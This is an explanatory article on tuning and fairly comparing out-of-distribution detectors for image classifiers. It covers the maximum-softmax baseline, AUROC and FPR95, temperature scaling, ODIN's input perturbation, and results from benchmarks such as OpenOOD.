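# Tuning out-of-distribution detectors with and without outlier data, and comparing them fairly

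## Detection scores, thresholds and the data used to set them

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning classifier was trained on. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives every picture one of those ten labels, even if the picture shows a handwritten digit or pure noise. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related problems. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that these fields had developed largely separately despite their shared ideas.

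In-distribution data come from the same source as the classifier's training set. An outlier, or out-of-distribution input, comes from a different source and usually belongs to a class the classifier never learned. Most detectors give each input a detection score, which is higher for inputs more like the training data, and flag every input that scores below a threshold. Many are post-hoc methods, which a developer can add to a trained classifier without retraining it. A detector often has parameters besides the threshold, and the developer has to set them on a sample of data. The detector's reported performance can depend heavily on what that sample contains.

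### The maximum-softmax baseline

A neural classifier with N classes produces N raw outputs for an input x, the logits f₁(x), …, f_N(x). The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

Sᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Softmax turns logits of 6, 5 and 0, for example, into 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and people commonly read that value as its confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using this largest softmax probability as the detection score. The method needs no computation beyond the classification itself, and its only parameter is the threshold. Later papers nearly always use it as a baseline.

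The maximum softmax probability is unreliable as a probability. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest gaps between them produce lopsided outputs, and a classifier seldom spreads its confidence evenly across the classes even when the input makes no sense. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The score is still useful for detection, which depends only on how it ranks inputs. In their experiment, a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

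How often in-distribution inputs score higher than outliers depends on the outliers. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in-distribution images outscored photographs of scenes 95% of the time. The figure was 75% for a classifier of newsgroup posts tested on topics left out of its training, and 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs, which are unusually close to its training text.

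### The measures, on ten scores

Those percentages are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs a detector accepts against the share of outliers it accepts, as the threshold becomes more lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because, if one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

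Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 0.99, 0.97, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.60, and five outliers score 0.90, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. Pairing each in-distribution input with each outlier gives 25 pairs. The first two in-distribution inputs score higher than all five outliers, and the other three score higher than four each. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 88%.

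FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting four would give 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 0.60. The detector then accepts one outlier, the one at 0.90, so FPR95 is 20%. Some papers instead report TNR@TPR95, the share of outliers rejected at the same threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95, or 80% here.

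AUROC and FPR95 can give different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the maximum-softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 network, using crops of Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. Its AUROC was 95.3%, which looks close to perfect, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that it accepted about one in three outliers as in-distribution.

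Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive when computing FPR95. Liang and colleagues use in-distribution inputs, and the definition above follows them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses outliers. A false positive is then an in-distribution input that the detector flags as an outlier, and the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. To catch all five outliers in the toy example, the threshold must lie above 0.90, which also rejects the in-distribution inputs at 0.89, 0.85 and 0.60. FPR95 is then 60% instead of 20% for the same ten scores. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

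### What a threshold needs and what a parameter needs

A developer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs without using any outliers. The developer scores a batch of in-distribution data that the classifier did not train on, then puts the threshold where 5% of the scores fall below it. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% as long as later in-distribution data resemble the batch, but the developer still doesn't know how many outliers the detector will miss.

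Choosing any other parameter for its effect on detection is different. Suppose the ten scores above come from setting A of some parameter, and setting B gives the same ten inputs new scores.

| | In-distribution scores | Outlier scores | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.89, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.60 | 20% | 88% |
| Setting B | 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% | 92% |

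The developer can read both thresholds off the in-distribution column, but can't tell from it which setting detects better. The lower in-distribution scores under B would not worsen detection if the outliers' scores fell further. Computing FPR95 requires outlier scores. Here, a developer minimising FPR95 would choose A and one maximising AUROC would choose B, but five different outliers could have put either setting ahead on both measures. Outliers used in this way to choose parameters are called tuning outliers, and those used only to measure the finished detector are called test outliers.

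Developers can also use outliers to set the threshold. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) aimed for the best accuracy on an equal mix of in-distribution inputs and outliers. So even for the maximum-softmax baseline, they picked the threshold that best separated the classifier's own data from one outlier dataset, then measured accuracy on a different one.

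### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on detection often speak of "calibrating" a score, and the word covers two procedures that need different data.

In the older sense, a classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. They found that modern networks were overconfident. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class companion of CIFAR-10, had an expected calibration error of 16.53%.

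Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single temperature T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Guo and colleagues chose the T that maximized the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out in-distribution data, and the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error fell to 1.26%. T is easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss, the negative log-likelihood, is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum whenever the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. The procedure uses no outliers and never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order.

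In the second sense, calibrating a detector means adjusting its score until it separates in-distribution inputs from outliers. Temperature can do this as well, because it can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability, even though it preserves the order of classes within each input. For example, an in-distribution input might have logits 6, 5 and 0, and an outlier might have logits 4, 2 and 2. At T = 1, their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the outlier scores higher. At T = 10, they are 0.41 and 0.38, so the in-distribution input scores higher.

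Estimating confidence and detecting outliers can call for very different temperatures. For their detector ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, Liang and colleagues used T = 1000 on a CIFAR-10 network. Dividing ordinary logits by 1,000 makes them almost equal, so each of the ten classes gets a probability close to 10%. That is far too low for a network that classified about 95% of test images correctly, and fitting the temperature by likelihood would never give such a high value. But the tiny differences that remain between the probabilities are enough for detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026) also reports better results at high temperatures, for a detector used on wireless data. Its FPR95 was 61.2% at a temperature of 0.1 and 46.1% at 10, and was lowest, at 46.0%, above 50.

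A temperature fitted to calibrate confidence helps detection a little. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) reports that it raised the area under the curve by at most 1% over the maximum-softmax baseline in any experiment. The paper explains that larger gains are unlikely because fitting to in-distribution data does not constrain confidence on other data.

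Readers of benchmark tables need to check which sense applies. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, described in *OpenOOD* (2022), has an entry called "TempScaling", after the confidence method, but the benchmark's developers used outlier data to choose its temperature for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They tried temperatures of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1000 and kept the one with the best AUROC on a validation set that included outliers.

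### Levels of data access

Two detectors with the same formula can therefore depend on very different information. The table orders the possibilities from most to least access to outliers.

| Level | What the developer uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in training | Real outliers, while training the classifier | Outlier exposure, which teaches the classifier to be unsure about them |
| Outliers from the test source for tuning | Real outliers from the collection that later supplies the test | Liang and colleagues |
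| Outliers from another source for tuning | Real outliers from a collection absent from the test | Shafaei and colleagues |
| Surrogate outliers | Stand-ins made without real outliers | Noise images |
| In-distribution data only | Held-out data from the training source | The 95% threshold; the temperature of Guo and colleagues |

The last two levels meet the outlier-free condition, under which no real outlier may play a part in training or in choosing parameters.

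Tuning a detector on outliers from the test source fits it to the kind of outlier it will be tested on, but in deployment nobody knows that kind beforehand. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, chose the parameters that minimised FPR95 on them, and reported results on the rest of that dataset, which contained the same kind of outlier. Zhang and colleagues list tuning on test outliers among the field's "erroneous practices". Liang and colleagues defended their approach by saying that the choice of tuning outliers appeared to be unimportant. However, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that changing the tuning set could change the ranking of several leading detectors.

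This level is hard to separate from the next. Zhang and colleagues tune CIFAR detectors on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and test them on its other classes and on further datasets. No class is used for both tuning and testing, which is an improvement, but the Tiny ImageNet photographs still come from one collection. By the table's definitions, this is tuning on the test source when the test images come from Tiny ImageNet, and on another source when they are handwritten digits. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of detectors that identify radio transmitters, makes the related criticism that assuming access to held-out data from a test collection may be unrealistic in practice.

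Surrogates come in several forms. Mondal and colleagues compare Gaussian noise images, adversarial examples (inputs altered very slightly to raise the classifier's error) and held-out training classes, which they use as outliers after retraining the network without them. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) uses a mixture of noise, averages of two random in-distribution images, and images cut into 16 shuffled patches. All of these surrogates still require the developer to make some choices. For example, Mondal and colleagues found that detection varied significantly with the strength of the noise.

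In the strictest case, where only in-distribution data is available, a developer can still set a threshold, fit a temperature for confidence, or use a fixed default. When outliers are unavailable, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) runs ODIN with T = 1000 and does not perturb the input, because it finds no principled way to choose theSIZE of the perturbation. This default needs no outliers, although its value is partly based on earlier experiments that used them. In-distribution data can also leak from tuning into testing. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) criticises an earlier method for using the same CIFAR validation images to set its parameters and to build its detection test, which may have inflated the results. Zhang and colleagues avoid this on CIFAR-10 by reserving 1,000 of the 10,000 official test images for tuning and testing on the other 9,000.

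## Temperature scaling and input perturbation

In ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), Liang and colleagues keep the maximum softmax probability as the detection score, but they divide the logits by a temperature T, usually a very high one, and shift every pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises the score. Neither change alters the network's weights. Besides the detection threshold, the method has two parameters, T and the perturbation size ε, and Liang and colleagues used outliers to choose both.

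### The procedure

With a temperature T, the softmax becomes

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Let S(x; T) be the largest of these N values and ŷ the class that has it. ODIN scores an image x as follows.

1. Run x through the network and compute log S(x; T).
2. Use backpropagation to obtain the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which log S rises as that value rises.
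3. Add ε to every pixel value whose entry is positive, and subtract ε from every pixel value whose entry is negative. Call the result x̃.
4. Run x̃ through the network and take S(x̃; T) as the detection score.
5. Accept the image if its score exceeds the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

The procedure needs no label because it raises the score of whichever class the network already predicts. For accepted images, the developer takes the prediction from the original x, so ODIN does not change how the network classifies them. With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is the maximum-softmax baseline.

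### What a high temperature does to the ranking

To see how temperature can reorder inputs, divide the numerator and denominator of S by exp(f_ŷ(x)/T):

S(x; T) = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/T), where Δⱼ = f_ŷ(x) − fⱼ(x)

Here Δⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. The top class has a gap of zero and contributes 1 to the sum. At T = 1, a class 2 points behind contributes 0.135 and a class 10 points behind contributes 0.00005. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the classes closest to the top one, and moving the others from 10 to 20 points behind makes no practical difference.

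When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δ/T) is close to 1 − Δ/T + Δ²/(2T²). Summing this over the classes gives

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / [N − ((N − 1)/T) · (U₁ − U₂/(2T))]

where U₁ is the mean of the N − 1 gaps between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the mean of their squares. N and T are the same for every input, so the score rises with U₁ − U₂/(2T). As T grows, the U₂ term vanishes and the ranking depends on U₁ alone. Liang and colleagues prove the limit exactly: T · (N − 1/S(x; T)) tends to (N − 1) · U₁(x) as T goes to infinity. Without perturbation, the detector's error rate at 95% acceptance therefore settles at a constant. In their experiments, temperatures above about 100 brought little further gain.

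U₁ is also N/(N − 1) times the difference between the top logit and the mean logit. So at a very high temperature, the softmax score ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the mean. Salehi and colleagues describe this as turning the softmax score back into a score in logit space.

Take a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog produces logits of 10, 8 and 0, and an outlier produces 9, 5 and 5.

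| T | Dog photograph (10, 8, 0) | Outlier (9, 5, 5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.965 | Outlier |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.787 | Outlier |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.527 | Dog photograph |
| 1000 | 0.33467 | 0.33422 | Dog photograph |

At T = 1, the dog photograph scores lower than the outlier because cat is a close second, and its large lead over truck barely affects the score. At T = 1000, both leads affect the score, and U₁ is 6 for the dog photograph (the mean of 2 and 10) and 4 for the outlier. The two scores switch order at a temperature of about 3.3. The scores at T = 1000 differ by only 0.0004, but a threshold between them separates the two inputs as well as it would if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1.

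The example follows a pattern that Liang and colleagues found in a DenseNet, a type of image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. For a picture of a dog, the logit for cat was close to the one for dog, and the logits for the vehicle classes were far lower. For a crop from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was large and the rest were close together. Across whole datasets, in-distribution images had larger values of U₁ than outliers. Among images with similar U₁, they also had larger values of U₂, probably because some classes in the training data resemble each other and others do not. In the example, U₂ is 52 for the dog photograph and 16 for the outlier. U₂ enters the formula with a minus sign, so at moderate temperatures it lowers in-distribution scores more than outlier scores, but a high temperature removes this effect.

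The explanation depends on outliers producing a different pattern of logits from in-distribution images, and some do not. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested it on an image of a red pepper, which belongs to one of the other 20. The pepper's logits looked much like those of an apple, a class the network had learned. For both images, the second and third largest logits were close to the largest, so temperature scaling could do little to separate them.

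### Why temperature does nothing with two classes

A two-class network has only one gap Δ, so the score is

S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

For every positive T, a larger Δ gives a larger S, so ranking by S is the same as ranking by Δ. With three or more classes, temperature can change the ranking because it alters how much each gap counts relative to the others.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark of 24 post-hoc detectors on three tasks, illustrates this. One was a two-class task, telling brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of cognitively normal people. The maximum-softmax baseline had an AUROC of 53.50% on outliers close to the training data, such as brain scans showing strokes or tumours, and 78.45% on distant outliers, which were scans of hearts and abdomens. Temperature scaling changed neither figure. On a three-class task, sorting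 cells in tumour images, it raised the AUROC for close outliers slightly, from 55.90% to 56.05%.

On the two-class task, ODIN scored 59.53% for close outliers and 58.63% for distant ones. Apart from rounding, the perturbation must account for the whole difference from the baseline, which was a gain of 6 points on close outliers and a loss of 20 on distant ones.

### How the perturbation separates inputs

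Liang and colleagues write the perturbed image as

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The two minus signs cancel, so this is the same as adding ε times the sign of the gradient. ODIN adapts the idea from adversarial examples, which shift pixels to lower the probability of the true class, but it shifts them to raise the probability of the class the network predicts.

For a small shift, log S changes by approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of the shift times the gradient entry. Each shift has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry, so every product is positive:

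log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The perturbation therefore raises the softmax score of every input, and raises it more for inputs with larger gradients. This helps detection if in-distribution inputs have larger gradients than outliers. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images had larger gradient norms than most outliers, even among images with equal softmax scores.

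Suppose an in-distribution image and an outlier, each with three pixels, both score 0.60 at T = 1. The gradient of the log score is (2, −1, 0.5) for the in-distribution image and (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) for the outlier, so the absolute values sum to 3.5 and 0.5. With ε = 0.01, both images shift by (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01). This raises the log score by 0.035 for the in-distribution image and by 0.005 for the outlier, so the in-distribution image now scores higher, at 0.621 compared with 0.603.

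A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so even a tiny shift in each can add up. The largest ε that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.

At T = 1000 the gradients are far smaller, but so are the differences between scores. For large T, log S is approximately a constant plus a fixed multiple of U₁. The perturbation then moves each image in the direction that raises U₁, and ODIN ranks images by roughly U₁(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓU₁(x)‖₁, which depends on ε but not on the exact temperature.

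A large ε can undo the gain because the straight-line approximation holds only near the original image. Suppose that, in the example, curvature subtracts 100ε² from the in-distribution image's gain and adds 50ε² to the outlier's.

| ε | Gain in log score, in-distribution image | Gain in log score, outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.060 |

The in-distribution image outscores the outlier by the most at ε = 0.01. The gap is gone at 0.02, and at 0.03 the outlier scores higher. Liang and colleagues also saw detection worsen at large ε and said the likely reason was that the higher-order terms grow. The best ε in the example depends on the slope and curvature of both images' scores, which is why tuning ε on outliers is appealing. However, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later chose ε from in-distribution data.

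### The parameters that Liang and colleagues chose

They searched ten values of the temperature T (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) and 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004, or 210 combinations. They chose T and ε separately for each pairing of a network with an outlier dataset, using 1,000 held-out outlier images. When they varied the size of the held-out set between 200 and 2,000 images, FPR95 tended to stabilise above about 1,000.

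They used a 100-layer DenseNet and two Wide ResNets, one with 28 layers and one with 40 narrower layers. They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and the 80-class subset of CIFAR-100. The other 20 classes, called CIFAR-20, then served as outliers. The remaining outliers were crops and shrunken copies of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs, the iSUN photographs, and two kinds of random noise. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scenes.

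In the published settings, the best T was 1000 for 55 of the 66 pairings and 1 for the other 11. Those 11 were all three CIFAR-20 pairings and eight pairings with noise images. For every other set of photographs, fixing T at 1000 would have given the same temperature as a search.

The values of ε were far less regular. The table gives the settings and results for the DenseNet, listing FPR95 first for the maximum-softmax baseline and then for ODIN.

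| Outliers | CIFAR-10: T, ε | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: T, ε | CIFAR-100: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 1000, 0.0014 | 34.7% → 4.3% | 1000, 0.0020 | 67.8% → 17.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 1000, 0.0014 | 40.8% → 7.5% | 1000, 0.0022 | 82.2% → 44.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 1000, 0 | 39.3% → 8.7% | 1000, 0.0038 | 69.4% → 17.6% |
| LSUN, resized | 1000, 0.0014 | 33.6% → 3.8% | 1000, 0.0018 | 83.3% → 44.0% |
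| iSUN | 1000, 0.0014 | 37.2% → 6.3% | 1000, 0.0020 | 84.8% → 49.5% |
| Uniform noise | 1000, 0.0014 | 23.5% → 0.0% | 1, 0.0024 | 88.3% → 0.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 1000, 0.0014 | 12.3% → 0.0% | 1, 0.0028 | 95.4% → 0.2% |

For LSUN crops, the best ε was 0 when the training data was CIFAR-10 and 0.0038 when it was CIFAR-100, a difference almost as wide as the search range. Both Wide ResNets showed the same jump. The choice of training classes could matter as much as the choice of dataset. The 28-layer Wide ResNet needed an ε of 0.0024 to 0.0038 when trained on all of CIFAR-100, but only 0.0002 to 0.0004 for the same outlier datasets when trained on 80 of its classes. A few of the Wide ResNet values, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, fall between the 21 steps of the stated search, so Liang and colleagues must have used finer steps in some cases.

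Near its best value, ε does not always need to be exact. On cropped Tiny ImageNet, the paper reports an FPR95 of 4.3% with ε = 0.0014 and 4.2% in a plot with ε = 0.0012. Liang and colleagues also report mostly similar error rates when they tuned on one outlier dataset and tested on another.

### Where ODIN worked and where it did not

In the best-known result, on cropped Tiny ImageNet, the share of outliers that the CIFAR-10 DenseNet accepted fell from about one in three to one in 23. Two other pairings in the table show the effect of each adjustment alone. With LSUN crops and CIFAR-10, ε was 0, so temperature alone reduced FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. With Gaussian noise and CIFAR-100, T stayed at 1, so the perturbation alone reduced it from 95.4% to 0.2%. Salehi and colleagues judge that temperature generally improves separation more than the perturbation. The LSUN result fits that judgment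 for photographs, but the noise result shows that the perturbation can have the larger effect.

The method helped less with the Wide ResNets than with the DenseNet. On the same cropped Tiny ImageNet images, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% with the 28-layer Wide ResNet and from 49.8% to 36.7% with the 40-layer one. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. For the 28-layer network and resized Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell by 20 points, from 45.6% to 25.5%, while AUROC rose by about one point, from 91.0% to 92.1%. Liang and colleagues selected the parameters to minimise FPR95, which may partly explain the difference.

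ODIN sometimes improved detection very little when the outliers closely resembled the training data. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, FPR95 went from 81.8% to 81.4% and AUROC from 76.1% to 76.7%. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger because the DenseNet classifies CIFAR-10 more accurately, at about 95% against 77% for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-20, the gains were 2 to 4 points across the three networks, and at least 78% of the outliers still passed as in-distribution.

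Liang and colleagues measured resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of images. The distance from the 80 training classes was 0.057 for CIFAR-20, about 0.1 for the resized photographs and about 0.4 for the cropped ones. Detection tended to improve as the distance grew. Resized photographs look more like CIFAR images than cropped ones do because they keep the overall layout of a scene, while a crop shows only a fragment of it.

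Zhang and colleagues leave the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN sets out of their benchmark because, they argue, resizing left obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. This objection casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 figures. It fits the CIFAR-100 results less well, because there the resized sets were much harder to detect than the cropped ones, and ODIN still accepted about 44% of the resized images.

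### The cost of the perturbation

Temperature scaling adds one division per class, while input perturbation adds a backward pass and a second forward pass for every input. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, classification and the maximum-softmax score together took 11.6 milliseconds on a GPU and 18.1 on a CPU for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbation phase took 39.2 and 242.4 milliseconds. The paper puts the slowdown at about 4 times on a GPU and more than 10 times on a CPU, with similar ratios for a ResNet, and presumes that energy use rises in proportion.

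The perturbation also requires the network's gradients, which a developer who receives only its outputs does not have. *Igeood* (2022) has a black-box setting, in which the temperature is the only parameter, and a grey-box setting, which adds the perturbation. The grey-box setting searches 21 values of ε over the same range that Liang and colleagues used. Setting ε to 0 removes the extra computation and the need for gradients.

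### Later tests of the perturbation

Other researchers have often found input perturbation of little use. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, ran ODIN on networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, found that perturbation brought no further improvement, and set ε to 0. With T = 1000 alone, average FPR95 over four outlier datasets fell from 77.0% to 73.0% for a ResNet and from 64.5% to 53.2% for a DenseNet. Temperature scaling still helped with larger images and more classes, though less than in the best CIFAR results.

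On the CIFAR datasets, Huang and colleagues fixed ε at 0.004, the top of the range that Liang and colleagues searched and never the best value in their settings. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN lowered FPR95 on LSUN crops from the baseline's 66.3% to 26.1%, but raised it from 86.3% to 94.8% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The LSUN result is consistent with the ε of 0.0038 that Liang and colleagues had found for the same kind of crops. ODIN also changes the temperature, so the worse result on SVHN may not be due to ε alone.

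*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) varied ε directly. Some perturbation improved ODIN when the outliers came from SVHN, but any perturbation made detection worse with LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 (object photographs). This conflicts with Liang and colleagues, who chose a positive ε for most of their LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pairings. However, their settings varied more than tenfold between similarly trained networks, so a different network could well explain the disagreement.

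A detection score can flag in-distribution images that the network is likely to misclassify, as well as outliers. Liang and colleagues saw this in ODIN. When they set the threshold to accept 80% of in-distribution images, a DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* also found that, in its tests with SVHN, a larger ε made the scores worse at finding misclassified images. When the detector had to catch both misclassified images and outliers, ε = 0 was best even with SVHN.

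### Temperature in a different score

A high temperature works well for the maximum softmax probability, but another score computed from the same outputs may need a low one. Huang and colleagues proposed GradNorm, a detector that uses gradients with respect to the network's weights instead of the image. It measures how far the softmax output is from equal probabilities for all classes, differentiates that distance with respect to the last layer's weights, and sums the absolute values of the derivatives. The sum tends to be larger for in-distribution inputs.

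The table shows FPR95 on an ImageNet network for some of the 15 temperatures tried, which ranged from 0.0625 to 1024. iNaturalist contains plants and animals, SUN and Places contain scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of surfaces.

| T | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 61.4% | 54.7% |
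| 2 | 58.1% | 41.0% | 55.7% | 65.9% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 71.7% | 47.4% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 63.1% |
| 16 | 79.5% | 55.1% | 68.7% | 74.7% | 69.5% |
| 1024 | 80.9% | 57.1% | 70.4% | 75.2% | 70.9% |

GradNorm had its best average at T = 1, only half a point ahead of T = 2. Huang and colleagues call it free of hyperparameters on the understanding that T stays at 1. T = 2 was better by about 5 points on the two scene datasets, so a developer tuning on scenes would have chosen it and then done worse on iNaturalist and Textures. At ODIN's usual temperature, GradNorm would lose about 16 points on average.

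Huang and colleagues derive the reason from GradNorm's formula. The score is the product of two factors, one computed from the features that enter the last layer and the other from the softmax probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The second factor, Σⱼ |1 − N·pⱼ|, shrinks towards zero as T grows and the probabilities become equal. This shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, and ODIN's scores also move closer together at high temperature. Temperature also changes what the factor measures. A confident prediction dominates it at T = 1, but at very high T it is proportional to the summed distances of all 1,000 logits from their mean, so the predicted class contributes only one of the 1,000 terms.

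### ODIN in benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

ODIN is still a standard point of comparison. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists it first among the post-hoc refinements of the softmax baseline, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) runs it with T fixed at 1000. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) discusses ODIN as one of the post-hoc methods, which it describes as requiring no access to outlier samples. ODIN with fixed parameters fits that description, but the version that produced the original results required outlier samples.

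The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues gives the broadest comparison on everyday photographs. It divides outliers into near ones, which resemble the training data or are hard to detect in practice, and far ones, such as digits and textures. The table shows AUROC for each group. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K.

| Training data | Maximum softmax: near / far | Temperature scaling: near / far | ODIN: near / far |
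|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 88.1% / 91.0% | 82.9% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 80.9% / 78.7% | 79.9% / 79.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 83.7% / 90.8% | 80.3% / 91.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% / 85.2% | 77.1% / 87.6% | 74.8% / 89.5% |

ODIN did worse than the baseline on near outliers in all four cases and better on far outliers in three. Temperature scaling alone beat the baseline in every comparison, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's near-outlier result varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points against 0.25 for the baseline.

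Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors on validation outliers, so a lack of outlier data did not cause these losses. ODIN with T = 1 and ε = 0 is the baseline, so a search that included those values and picked the best setting for the test outliers could not have fallen below it. Either the search left that setting out, or the parameters that worked best on the validation outliers were not the best for the near outliers in the test.

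A simpler detector in the same benchmark uses the largest logit as its score, with no softmax, temperature or perturbation. This achieves much of what a high temperature does, because the high-temperature limit of the softmax score differs only in subtracting the mean logit. The detector beat ODIN on near outliers in all four cases, by 1 to 5 points, and matched it on ImageNet-1K's far outliers, at 89.6% against 89.5%.

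On medical images, ODIN ranked 15th of the 24 detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues tested. Its average AUROC on near outliers was 54.2%, against 53.2% for the baseline, both close to guessing. Results varied widely by task. ODIN beat the baseline by 5 points on the tumour-cell task. On surgical-instrument recognition, it scored below the baseline on near outliers (41.8% against 50.2%) but well above it on far ones (71.8% against 32.5%), even though Gutbrod and colleagues had tuned all the detectors on near outliers.

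The instrument classifier caused part of the problem. When it labelled an image as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% for in-distribution images but 94% for images from a dataset of robotic surgery. A detector that relies on the top class standing out more for in-distribution inputs will rank such images the wrong way round. The four highest-ranked detectors in the benchmark all used the network's internal features.

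## Combining features from several layers

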